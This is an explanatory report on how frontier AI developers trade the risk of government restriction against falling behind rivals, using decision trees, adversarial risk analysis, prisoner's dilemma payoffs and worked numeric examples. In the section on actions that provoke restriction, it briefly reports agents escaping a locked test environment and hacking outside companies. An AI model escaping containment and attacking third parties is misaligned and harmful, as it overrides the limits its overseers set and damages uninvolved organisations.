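# How AI developers weigh expected regulation against falling behind competitors

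## The choice between provoking restriction and falling behind

Developers of the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete for customers, staff and capital under governments that have begun to limit what they may release. A developer sometimes considers a step that would strengthen its position but could also provoke a restriction, which here means any outside limit, from a ban to an official request to delay a release. If the developer holds back, a rival may get ahead.

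The simplest case involves a developer, its nearest rival and a government. The developer has finished a model that would earn revenue from the day of its release. The rival will have a comparable model in three months, and this gap is the developer's lead. The government has evidence that the model can break into computer systems, and may order the developer to withdraw it if it goes on general sale. The developer can release now and risk the order, or wait and lose some of its lead. A three-month lead is realistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

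A developer's rival faces the same choice and knows that the developer faces it too. Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer to move faster because its rivals may. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the harm in its definition of the term, under which competitors develop and deploy rapidly and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Separating the pressure from the harm is useful because a developer can feel pressure to move faster without doing so.

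### Actions that can provoke restriction

Releasing a model widely is the most obvious way a developer can provoke restriction. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), it did so after another US company told senior officials about a way around the models' safety guardrails.

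A developer can also keep a model in-house and use it to build its successor. Outsiders see little of this, so they may react late. But according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model this way. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.

Refusing a government customer's terms carries a different risk, because the government can itself restrict the developer. When Anthropic tried to limit how the US government could use its models, the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that warns buyers against using a supplier. Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) treats the designation as the start of a wider shift towards national-security control of AI.

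Public political positions are harder to assess. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that allies of President Trump blamed Amodei for the new scrutiny. One of them, the investor David Sacks, complained that Amodei came to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. But the model Amodei described could find serious software flaws, and officials might have reacted to that no matter who told them.

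Accidents in testing can also provoke restriction, and developers affect that risk by choosing which tests to run and behind what barriers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* counts that disclosure among the triggers of growing calls for government intervention. These calls are an example of backlash, a political or public reaction to a developer's action that makes restriction more likely. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* thought that developers would take easy precautions to avoid backlash because they don't want an AI equivalent of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. On that view, fear of restriction makes developers more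 careful even before any rules are written.

### Kinds of restriction, and whom they bind

The table runs roughly from mild to severe. Its last two rows are proposals.

| Restriction | Who can impose it | Instance in 2026 | Whom it binds | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request to narrow or delay a release | Executive officials, without a legal order | OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers whom the administration approved | One developer | O'Brien |
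| Government review before release | The president, by executive order | Vetting of up to 30 days, formally voluntary | Developers that take part | O'Brien |
| Adverse designation as a supplier | The government as customer | Anthropic as a supply-chain risk | One developer | Mondaq |
| Licence requirement for access to a model | The Commerce Department | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic then disabled for all users | One developer | Mondaq |
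| Compulsory wait before a model helps build its successor | Congress | Amodei's proposal of 60 to 90 days | Every leading US developer | Tech Trenches |
| Block on training or deploying models above a capability threshold | Congress, or an agency it empowers | Amodei's proposal, where safety has not kept up | Every US developer above the threshold | WPXI |

The order is only rough. A developer with few public contracts may mind a supplier designation less than a nonbinding request that costs it a month of sales. The upper rows are also not independent of the lower ones. The pre-release review is formally voluntary, but Mondaq describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a de facto licensing system whose terms the administration had not published by mid-October.

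Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe escalation, the move from a milder restriction to a harsher one, as a sequence of decisions. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either toughens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may eventually leave the market. In this scheme, fear of a later, harsher step is one reason to comply with the first. By this reasoning, a developer with a finished model should consider what an official request might lead to, as well as the burden of the request itself.

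Other states can impose restrictions too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes how two Chinese ministries proposed 40 additions to their list of controlled technologies in October 2026. Many of the additions are in AI, and 14 of the 40 are outright export prohibitions.

For competition, whom a restriction binds matters as much as how severe it is. The June order on Anthropic applied to one company. It came as a letter to the firm, and nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. An industry-wide restriction applies to everyone who engages in the restricted activity. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) explains one example, a rule on exports of advanced chips and remote access to computing power that has been in force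 since 19 November. A three-month delay imposed only on a developer with a three-month lead erases that lead, while the same delay imposed on every competitor at once leaves their order unchanged. Employees of AI companies petitioned Washington in July 2026 for a limit of the second kind, known as a common rule. Fortune (2026) describes their demand to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

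Two things blur the distinction between general and company-specific rules. A rule that applies above a capability threshold reaches the leading developer first, so for some months it can bind only that company. And a rule that covers every US developer still doesn't bind Chinese ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but that this is hard to do beyond a single country's borders. The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and policy proposals, gives a partial answer in *How to pace the US frontier*, arguing that a US slowdown would also slow China because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. The strength of that argument depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work.

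### What falling behind costs

A developer that falls behind loses revenue first, because customers can switch to a better or less restricted model. Amodei says that rivals sometimes try to win customers from Anthropic by pointing to its strict biological safeguards (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*).

Investment should follow revenue. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Yet in the one visible market reaction, the shares closed 15.9 percent higher on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to training the next model. An index provider was adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, which obliged some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

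A developer that falls behind may lose researchers who prefer to work on the best model. But Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies took an interest in the practice once candidates told them this. If he is right, caution offsets some of the staff losses that falling behind would cause.

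Amodei argues that a developer at the front can pull the others towards safer practice "with more force", though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that racing for the lead induces others to race, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei grants in a footnote that the example still works from behind, only less powerfully. So they disagree about how much influence a developer loses by falling behind, and neither offers a measurement. This matters because a developer that believes only the leader has influence can justify almost any risky release as good for safety.

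All these losses come quickly because leads are short. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead but about 6 percent of a two-year lead. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" for this reason. He had earlier said that holding back the general release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models from February to June probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

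A developer that postpones releasing a model loses sales but can still use the model internally. Postponing training delays both the model and its successors. In either case, the developer loses less if its rivals also slow down.

### Expected value, dominance and equilibrium

A developer can compare releasing a model with waiting by calculating the expected value of each, which is the average of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In an invented example, releasing the finished model is worth 100 to the developer if no restriction follows and 20 if the government orders a withdrawal, while waiting is worth 60 for certain. If the chance of an order is 30 percent, release has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, so the developer should release. At 50 percent the two options are equal, and above that waiting is better. The calculation leaves out how a rival would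 respond to either choice.

In a game-theoretic model that includes the rival, developers A and B each choose between racing and pacing. Pacing means deliberately developing more slowly than one could, without necessarily stopping. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by racing and 2 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is therefore A's dominant option, meaning that it is better for A whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would get 2 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither A nor B can gain by changing strategy alone.

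Axios applies the term "prisoner's dilemma" to AI developers, whose employees wrote in their petition of "intense competitive pressure" that keeps any one company from slowing by itself. Whether the term fits depends on the payoffs. If the last cell were 2.5, 2.5 instead of 1, 1, racing would still be dominant, but both developers would prefer the race to a joint slowdown and would gain nothing from a common rule. The dilemma also assumes a single round. Over many rounds, each side can respond to the other's last move, and cooperation may survive if each can see what the other did. That is hard to see in AI training. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run that the company says it postponed.

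If the government punishes only a developer that races, and the penalty lowers that developer's payoff by 1.5, pacing becomes the dominant strategy. Racing against a pacing rival now yields 1.5 instead of 3, less than the 2 from pacing, and racing against a racing rival yields −0.5, less than the 0 from pacing. The result is different if any racing triggers an industry-wide restriction that lowers both developers' payoffs by 1.5. When B paces, A still does better by pacing, which yields 2, than by racing, which yields 1.5. But when B races, the restriction comes whatever A does, and A does better by racing, which yields −0.5, than by pacing, which yields −1.5. Both pacing and both racing are now equilibria, and each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. The threat of a general restriction is therefore a weaker deterrent than a penalty of the same size aimed only at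 whoever provoked it. A developer that expects its rival to bring on restrictions anyway has a reason to make what gains it can before they arrive.

### What the evidence can establish

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of three competing developers. In the model, they would pass through the most dangerous stretch of AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule, and restraint by one developer achieves much less than such a rule. However, Gan assumed the 18-month figure and set the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce it. He describes his figures as a scenario, not as estimates. The direction of such a result deserves more trust than its size, provided that the direction holds when the assumptions change.

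In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants who lagged in the race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This is evidence about how people behave in a game where the experimenters set the danger and the benefit of speed. A company's board has to guess at both, and it also answers to shareholders and regulators, who are not part of the game.

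Some company statements are riskier to get wrong than others. A false claim in a prospectus carries legal risk, while a chief executive can write more freely in an essay. Amodei's essays also argue for laws that would bind his competitors. Even if a company means what it writes, its documents don't show what it would do when it has more to lose by sticking to it.

A case can show that something is possible, but it seldom shows why it happened. Before the June 2026 order, Anthropic had released a powerful model widely, quarrelled with the government over military use, and warned Washington about its own technology. A competitor or some other US company had also reported a flaw in the guardrails. Any of these may have been decisive, and no one can observe whether the order would still have come if Anthropic had held the model back.

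## Decision analysis of one developer's choice

A developer considering a release has to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of restriction, which nobody can observe even afterwards. Decision analysis is a family of methods for choices of this kind. The decision maker lists the options, gives every possible event a probability and every result a value, and picks the option with the highest expected value. The analysis takes one developer's point of view and treats the actions of its rival and the government as uncertain events whose probabilities depend on what the developer does.

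### Trees and diagrams

The basic tool is the decision tree, which *Introduction to Decision Trees* describes as a drawing of the available decisions, the events that may follow and the outcome of each combination. In the opening example, the first fork is the developer's choice to release the finished model to everyone, give it to a few selected users before offering it widely (a staged release), or hold it back. The next fork, which the developer does not control, is whether the government restricts the model. If it does, a further fork covers how harsh the restriction becomes.

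The developer solves the tree backwards, a procedure known as rollback. It starts at the tips and replaces each fork it does not control with its expected value. At each fork where it chooses, it keeps only the best branch. When it reaches the root, it has the best first move and a plan for what to do after each later event.

Decision trees grow quickly. Three release options, two possible moves by the rival and four possible outcomes with the government give 24 endpoints, and a court ruling that could go either way doubles that to 48. An influence diagram holds the same information with a single node for each decision, uncertainty or value, and arrows between them. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s and say it replaced awkward work on decision trees. An arrow into an uncertainty means that the node it comes from bears on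 that uncertainty. An arrow into a decision means that the decision maker will know what happened at the earlier node before choosing. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, gives the example of a holiday for which the weather forecast arrives before the deposit is due.

Drawing the arrows also makes the analyst separate cause from correlation. Shachter uses the example of a fuel gauge. A driver can read the fuel level from the gauge, but pushing the needle to full adds no fuel. A developer that studies past restrictions can also mistake correlation for cause. If the companies that released most widely also had the most capable models, the government may have reacted to the capability, in which case holding back the release would have changed little.

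Each event needs an exact definition before anyone assigns numbers to it. Decision analysts test a definition by asking whether a clairvoyant who knew the whole future could say if the event had happened, without asking what the words meant. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) lists passing this clairvoyance test as part of using intuition effectively. "The government restricts the model" fails the test because it could describe either a polite request or a ban. If a developer's policy staff include polite requests when they estimate the probability of restriction, but its finance staff estimate only the cost of a ban, the company will multiply a high probability by a high cost and overestimate its expected loss.

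Sensitivity analysis means changing the numbers in the decision tree to see which changes would alter the choice. Coles and Rowley (1995), in *Revisiting decision trees*, suggest building the tree in a spreadsheet for this, because managers are often reluctant to use the mathematics directly.

### Predicting the regulator and the rival

Shachter describes a clinic that is deciding whether to offer a screening test. The patient chooses the treatment that follows, so to the clinic that choice is an uncertainty. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2019) likewise turns a rival bidder's decision into a chance event in the first bidder's diagram.

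Adversarial risk analysis estimates the probability of events that depend on another party's choice. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) traces the method to problems in counterterrorism and corporate competition and describes it as a combination of statistical risk analysis and game theory. The other party need not be hostile. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an employee who wants a raise and begins by working out what the boss values. A developer can analyze an official's choice in the same way. It sets out the choice as the official would see it and puts a probability distribution on every part it doesn't know. It then draws thousands of possible officials from those distributions and works out what each would choose. The fraction who would restrict the model is the developer's estimate of the probability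 of restriction.

Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, give a version simple enough to calculate by hand. The other party can do nothing, which it values somewhere between 0 and 1, or act, which is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It acts if its chance of success is higher than the value of doing nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer estimates that an official's order would have a 0.50 chance of success after a full release, and that the official values doing nothing at 0.60. If the developer were certain of both figures, it would predict no order. But if it treats the gap of 0.10 as an estimate with a normally distributed error and a standard deviation of 0.26, there is a 35 percent chance that acting is worth more to the official than doing nothing, and that the official therefore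 acts. If the developer holds the model back, the official has less reason to act. Raising the value of doing nothing to 0.77 lowers the chance of an order to 15 percent.

All of the risk in this example comes from what the developer doesn't know about the official. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.52, the two chances become 42 and 30 percent, and the difference between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12. A developer that knows less about its regulator will therefore conclude that releasing makes less difference. It would be wrong to take comfort from that, because the smaller difference reflects only the developer's ignorance.

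The timing of each party's move affects what the developer has to estimate. A regulator sees the release before it responds, so the developer needs a separate estimate of the regulator's likely response for each of its own options. A rival often decides without seeing the developer's choice, and may be guessing about the developer in turn. This guessing could continue through endless levels, but Banks and colleagues report that people rarely reason more than two levels deep outside highly structured games such as chess. The developer may also be unsure how the other party makes decisions. Banks and colleagues handle this by assigning a probability to each possible method, for example a one-third chance that an opponent plays an equilibrium strategy and a two-thirds chance that it reasons in some simpler way.

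Standard game theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that the players know each other's aims and beliefs and know that the others know them. Adversarial risk analysis drops this assumption, which suits AI developers, who conceal much from one another. But it doesn't resolve the prisoner's dilemma. Banks and colleagues show that the method never selects a dominated option as long as every move by the opponent has a nonzero probability. With the payoffs in the earlier racing table, a developer using the method would race whatever it believed about its rival. Finding a way to avoid that outcome requires a model of the whole competition.

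*Supporting product launching decisions with adversarial risk analysis* (Arce, Das and Ríos Insua, 2025) comes closest to the developer's problem. It advises a software company on when to launch, at what price and at what quality. If the company launches early, competitors can exploit the remaining flaws, and if it launches late, it loses the advantage of being first. The company simulates its rivals' launches by solving each rival's problem many times, varying the inputs to reflect its uncertainty. Where it knows little about a rival, the paper suggests starting from the company's own costs and preferences and adding noise. For AI developers, that may work for the price of computing power, but it works less well for attitudes to restriction, because a developer with large government contracts is a poor guide to one without any. The general model also treats new regulation as an outside condition,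 like the state of the economy, so an AI developer has to add the launch's effect on regulation.

### The decision rule

Let p be the chance of restriction if the developer acts and p0 the chance if it does not. The difference, p − p0, is the added probability of restriction. Let C be the expected cost of restriction once it begins, G the gain from acting, q the chance that a rival moves first if the developer waits, and D the loss if the rival does. Then

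value of acting = G − pC

value of waiting = −qD − p0C

Acting is better when G − pC is greater than −qD − p0C. Adding pC and qD to both sides gives the rule: act if

**G + qD > (p − p0)C**

The left side is the benefit of acting, including the loss the developer avoids by not letting the rival go first. The right side is the extra restriction that the action causes.

The developer should use p − p0 rather than p alone, because some restriction may come anyway. But subtracting p0 can also make a developer reckless. If it believes restriction is nearly certain whatever it does, p − p0 is close to zero and almost any release passes.

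The rule also assumes that a restriction would harm the developer equally whether or not the developer provoked it. But an angry government may impose a harsher one. C then needs two values, C1 if the developer acts and C0 if it waits, and the right side becomes pC1 − p0C0.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented, and values are in arbitrary units of value to the developer. The developer gains G = 6 by releasing the model. If it waits, the rival moves first with probability q = 0.5, and the developer would then lose D = 8. The benefit of a full release is therefore 6 + 0.5 × 8 = 10. The probability of restriction is p = 0.35 with a full release and p0 = 0.15 without one, as in the calculation about the official, so a full release raises it by 0.20.

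C depends on how far the restriction escalates.

| Where restriction ends up | Chance, once restriction starts | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays mild | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| It becomes a suspension | 0.3 | 40 | 12 |
| It becomes severe | 0.1 | 220 | 22 |
| Expected cost, C | | | 40 |

Only one restriction in ten leads to the severe outcome, so the overall chance of that outcome after a full release is 0.35 × 0.1, or 3.5 percent. Yet it accounts for 22 of the 40 units of expected cost, or 55 percent. A developer that planned for the most likely restriction would use a cost of 10 and underestimate C by three-quarters.

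With C = 40, the added restriction from a full release lowers the developer's payoff by 0.20 × 40 = 8 on average. Full release is therefore better than holding the model back by 10 − 8 = 2.

A staged release keeps 60 percent of the benefit, which is 6, and lowers the chance of restriction to 0.20. The added probability of restriction is 0.05 and the added expected loss is 0.05 × 40 = 2, so the net gain is 4, the highest of the three options. Staged release does better than full release because it removes three-quarters of the added risk while giving up two-fifths of the benefit. If it kept less than 40 percent of the benefit, because the selected users were few or paid little, full release would be better.

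### Changing the assumptions

The table shows how the two kinds of release compare with holding back, which counts as zero.

| What changes | C | Full release | Staged release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | +2 | +4 |
| Severe outcome at 0.2, mild at 0.5 | 61 | −2.2 | +2.95 |
| Restriction also hurts rivals | 20 | +6 | +5 |
| No rival would move first (q = 0) | 40 | −2 | +1.6 |
| Restriction costs half as much if the developer held back | 40 or 20 | −1 | +1 |

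Full release becomes worse than holding back once the chance of a severe outcome passes about 15 percent, and few people could say with confidence whether that chance is 10 percent or 20. Staged release stays positive in every row, and holding back would be the best choice only if C were above 120.

In the third row, C is lower because under a restriction that stops everyone, the developer loses sales but keeps its position relative to competitors. Full release is the best option when C is below about 27. As in the racing table, the threat of an industry-wide restriction deters less than the threat of one aimed at a single company.

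Changing one number at a time can mislead when the numbers are connected. A rival's release might provoke a restriction that covers both companies. Suppose p0 is 0.25 if the rival moves first and 0.05 if it does not, which averages 0.15 when q is 0.5. If q rises to 0.8, the benefit of a full release rises to 12.4. p0 also rises, to 0.21, so the added probability of a restriction falls to 0.14 and full release nets +6.8. Leaving p0 at 0.15 would give a net of only +4.4. A fast rival therefore strengthens the case for release both by raising its benefit and by reducing the probability of restriction that it adds.

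### What advance consultation is worth

Decision analysis can estimate how much it is worth to learn something before making a choice. *The Value of Information in War* credits this theory to Ronald Howard of Stanford, in 1966, and illustrates it with a 500-dollar suit and a 10 percent chance of heavy rain, which give anyone without an umbrella an expected loss of 50 dollars. If an umbrella costs 20 dollars, it is worth buying even without a forecast. With a perfect forecast, the owner of the suit would buy one only when rain was coming, at an average cost of 2 dollars. The forecast is therefore worth 18 dollars, the difference between the two costs.

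The closest a developer can come to getting a forecast is to consult the regulator before release. The developer can't usefully ask whether a restriction will come, because the answer depends on what the developer does next. Shachter handles such problems by splitting the uncertainty into a part that the decision maker affects and a part that it doesn't. The regulator's attitude belongs to the second part, and the developer could learn it before choosing.

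Suppose the regulator is equally likely to be strict or tolerant. If it is strict, the added probability of restriction is 0.40 for full release and 0.10 for staged release. If it is tolerant, both are zero. The averages are 0.20 and 0.05, as before, and C is again 40.

| | Full release | Staged release | Hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict regulator | −6 | +2 | 0 |
| Tolerant regulator | +10 | +6 | 0 |
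| Average | +2 | +4 | 0 |

Without consulting, the developer chooses staged release and expects a payoff of +4. If it knows the regulator's attitude, it chooses staged release under a strict regulator and gets +2, or full release under a tolerant one and gets +10. The average is +6, so knowing the attitude is worth 2 units.

All of that value comes from the case where the regulator is tolerant and the developer learns that it can release more widely than planned. Learning that the regulator is strict doesn't change the developer's decision, since it would have chosen a staged release anyway. Consultation therefore makes this developer bolder on average. It can also make a developer more cautious, but only when the stakes are higher. At C = 61, staged release under a strict regulator nets −0.1, so the developer would rather hold back.

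Real consultation gives a less reliable answer, because officials change their minds or get overruled. If the answer is right 80 percent of the time, it is worth 0.8 units instead of 2. If it is right two-thirds of the time or less, it is worth nothing, because the developer would choose a staged release whatever the officials said.

Asking the regulator can also change the answer. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends the theory to cases in which gathering information alters what the other parties do. A developer that asks whether its model will cause trouble reveals that it might. Suppose the developer would still learn the regulator's attitude exactly, but asking raises the chance that the attitude is strict. Once that chance passes 75 percent, the developer does better by not asking. This result is uncomfortable because the regulator may have become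 stricter for good reason. It also ignores what happens if the regulator later finds out that the developer kept quiet. Regulators can choose their answers strategically too, and analyzing that requires a game-theoretic model with the regulator as a player.

### Delay as an option

A developer can also learn by waiting. In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who observe that a firm considering a new technology chooses between adopting it now and deferring the decision. On that view, a developer that holds its model back can still release it later, and that option has value if the developer may learn something in the meantime that would change its choice.

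Suppose that, in the example, the regulator's attitude will become public in a month. A developer that waits for the news before choosing can expect +6, minus any losses from the delay, while an immediate staged release gives +4. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if those losses are less than 2 units. Since D is 8, a 25 percent chance that the rival moves first during that month is enough to cancel the 2-unit advantage, even before counting lost sales. The option to wait is less valuable when the developer's lead is shorter.

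A staged release also keeps an option open, because the developer can widen it later. A comparison that ignores later choices undervalues the steps that are easiest to extend. Suppose the developer learns from the reaction to the staged release which kind of regulator it faces, and widening the release under a tolerant one recovers half of the 4 units of benefit lost by staging. That adds 2 units half the time, which raises the value of staged release from +4 to +5. When C is 20, the same addition raises it from +5 to +6, equal to full release.

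Rinehart analyzes the government's option to act now or keep its authority in reserve until it sees where problems arise, and he argues that with new technologies legislators should often wait. That flexibility creates regulatory uncertainty for companies. He thinks this explains why large technology firms ask for federal rules, which cost them something but reduce their legal risk. He does not discuss a potential deadlock in which a developer waits to learn the government's attitude while the government waits to see what a release does, so neither gets the information it is waiting for. His case for waiting is weakest where harm is hard to reverse, because the power to act later is then worth little.

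### Spending a lead on delay

Besides waiting to learn more about the government, a developer might delay to do safety research. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 account of a debate about pausing AI, describes a "surgical pause", in which a leading developer continues until its systems are close to being dangerous, then pauses for safety research until its rivals have almost caught up. Researchers learn more from advanced systems than from weak ones, so a month of work at that stage is worth more than a month now. If the West were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the account puts the right length at 1.9999 years. A single leader could do this without anyone's agreement, although an agreement would allow a longer pause.

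The rule as stated doesn't account for this argument because it omits the value of making the system safer. Acting at once gives up that value, so it can be added to the right side as S. The developer should then act if G + qD exceeds (p − p0)C + S. S may be small early in development, but near the danger point it could outweigh all the other terms.

*Pause For Thought* acknowledges that a developer may not know when it is near the danger point or how large its lead is, and reports that supporters advise being very conservative about both. A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much uncertainty about the lead matters. Suppose the developer gains 1 unit from each month of safety work and loses 8 units if the rival gets ahead. With a lead of exactly three months, it should delay for just under three months and gain about 3 units. If the lead is equally likely to be one,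 three or five months, the same delay has a one-in-three chance of letting the rival get ahead and is worth only 3 − 8/3, or about 0.3 units. The best choice is then a delay of just under one month, even though the average lead is still three months.

A developer can also use its lead only once. If it pauses too early, it will have no lead left when the danger arrives, and *Pause For Thought* notes that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to pause and so lose ground. A developer could also wait too long, saving its lead for a danger point that it recognises only afterwards. With leads as short as Amodei estimates, either mistake could waste most of the lead.

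A public pause may also make restriction more likely by raising p0. A developer that says it is delaying because of the danger gives officials a reason to act. David Sacks's complaint about Amodei's visit to Washington suggests that this reaction is possible. A developer might still think the warning worth giving, but it should account for that reaction when comparing a quiet delay with a public one.

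### Weak estimates and missing costs

Every result above depends on estimates of how governments will behave, and Banks and colleagues call the probability of the other party's actions the hardest input to obtain. Restrictions on AI developers have been few and varied, so the estimate depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose two of five comparable releases had led to restriction. Banks and colleagues give a standard formula that treats the analyst's prior belief as a set of earlier cases and adds the new counts to it. An analyst who starts with the equivalent of one restriction in two cases arrives at 3/7, or 43 percent. One who starts with one in ten arrives at 3/15, or 20 percent. With the example's other numbers, full release beats holding back only if p is below 40 percent, so the two analysts would disagree about whether to release fully after seeing the same record.

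Judgment can fill the gap only if it is coherent, and Gomez and colleagues found that it often isn't. In April 2019 they asked 96 people to forecast three decisions by well-known figures, such as whether Theresa May would call an election within 30 days. Participants gave a direct probability, then estimated the decision maker's chance of success and the lowest chance of success at which that person would act. About 30 percent of the direct forecasts contradicted the same participant's other answers, and nearly 64 percent of participants contradicted themselves at least once. When asked again, few corrected the contradiction. A company's policy staff should know more about their own regulator than these laboratory volunteers knew about the people they were forecasting, but the staff also have more reason to want a particular answer.

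People can make a motivated estimate without lying. In the worked example, suppose someone argues that a severe restriction is unrealistic and that those cases would end in suspension instead. The chance of suspension then becomes 0.4, and C falls from 40 to 22. Full release now nets +5.6 against +4.9 for staged release, so one plausible argument has reversed the recommendation. A company can guard against this by assigning the estimates of p and C to people who don't gain from the release, and by recording their figures before anyone calculates the result.

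Defenders of the method reply that a developer who skips the calculation still makes the same guesses, but nobody can check them. Gomez and colleagues argue that splitting a hard judgment into easier ones spares people from doing complicated modelling in their heads and makes them rely less on rules of thumb that introduce bias. Banks and colleagues accept that decision makers know their probabilities and values only approximately, but consider this enough for many applications. The example gives them some support, since staged release stays positive under quite different assumptions, though it gives less support to any claim about the exact size of the advantage.

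Averaging is also a problem when one outcome could destroy the company. The calculation treats a 10 percent chance of losing 220 as equal to a certain loss of 22, but few boards would consider them equal. The usual remedy is to replace money with utility, a scale that gives ruinous losses more than their face value. If the loss from the severe outcome is multiplied by 1.5, C becomes 51 and the value of full release drops to −0.2. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If the severe restriction followed a disaster, other people would bear the rest of the loss, and the company's own C would understate the total.

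Errors in the estimates also tend to go together, because a developer that underestimates how dangerous its model looks will probably underestimate both the chance of restriction and its severity. Suppose the model is equally likely to look alarming, with an added probability of 0.35 and a C of 65, or harmless, with 0.05 and 15. Multiplying the averages, which are still 0.20 and 40, gives an added cost of 8. But the true average added cost is half of 0.35 × 65 plus half of 0.05 × 15, or 11.75, so full release nets −1.75 instead of +2. The rule works only if C is the average cost in the cases where the action causes restriction, which here is nearly 59.

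Shachter describes a similar error in contract bidding. For years the accepted model assumed that a company that knew its own bid could learn nothing more about a contract's value from competitors' bids. Oil companies lost many millions of dollars on leases in the Gulf of Mexico before analysts found the mistake in 1971. The company that wins an auction is likely to be the one that most overestimated the prize, a problem known as the winner's curse. Likewise, if several AI developers have similar models, the first to release may be the one that most underestimates the danger. A developer that is alone in wanting to release should raise its estimate of the risk, unless it knows something the others don't.

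The calculation counts harm to outsiders only where it leads to restriction. Suppose that full release adds 5 units of expected harm to other people and staged release adds 1. Counting that harm in full lowers the value of full release from +2 to −3 and that of staged release from +4 to +3. Defenders of the calculation can easily add such a term, but its size is disputed, because a developer may argue that a rival would soon release a similar model anyway and that its own release therefore adds little harm. Every developer can make that argument, and if they all do, none of their calculations will include the harm that results.

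The tree also contains only the options that somebody thought of. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Value of Information Four Examples* points out that decision analysis assumes a complete and unbiased model, whereas in a problem such as choosing a career, finding the options is probably harder than picking one. If nobody had thought of staged release, the developer in the example would have chosen full release at +2 without knowing that a better option existed.

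Duties are the hardest consideration to fit into this analysis. A developer may have promised not to release a model without certain safeguards, or may owe the government an honest account of what the model can do. A cost-benefit calculation treats breaking the promise as one more cost, which a large enough G would outweigh. The analysis can instead include duties as limits on the available choices. Arce and colleagues, for instance, maximise expected utility subject to constraints on what the company may choose. A developer could similarly rule out every option that breaks a promise before comparing the rest. It would still have to decide which promises are binding, and it can't do that by estimating G and C.

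## Mathematical models of competing developers

The rule for a single developer treats q, the chance that a rival moves first, as a number to estimate. In a competition, q depends on what the rival chooses, and the rival is making the same calculation about the developer. A game-theoretic model solves for both choices together by finding an equilibrium. The modeller must first specify what the competitors want, what they can see and where the danger comes from, and models that differ on these points can lead to opposite advice.

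### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n developers competing to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, so a developer can gain more by lowering its safety when μ is small.

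A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the developer does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

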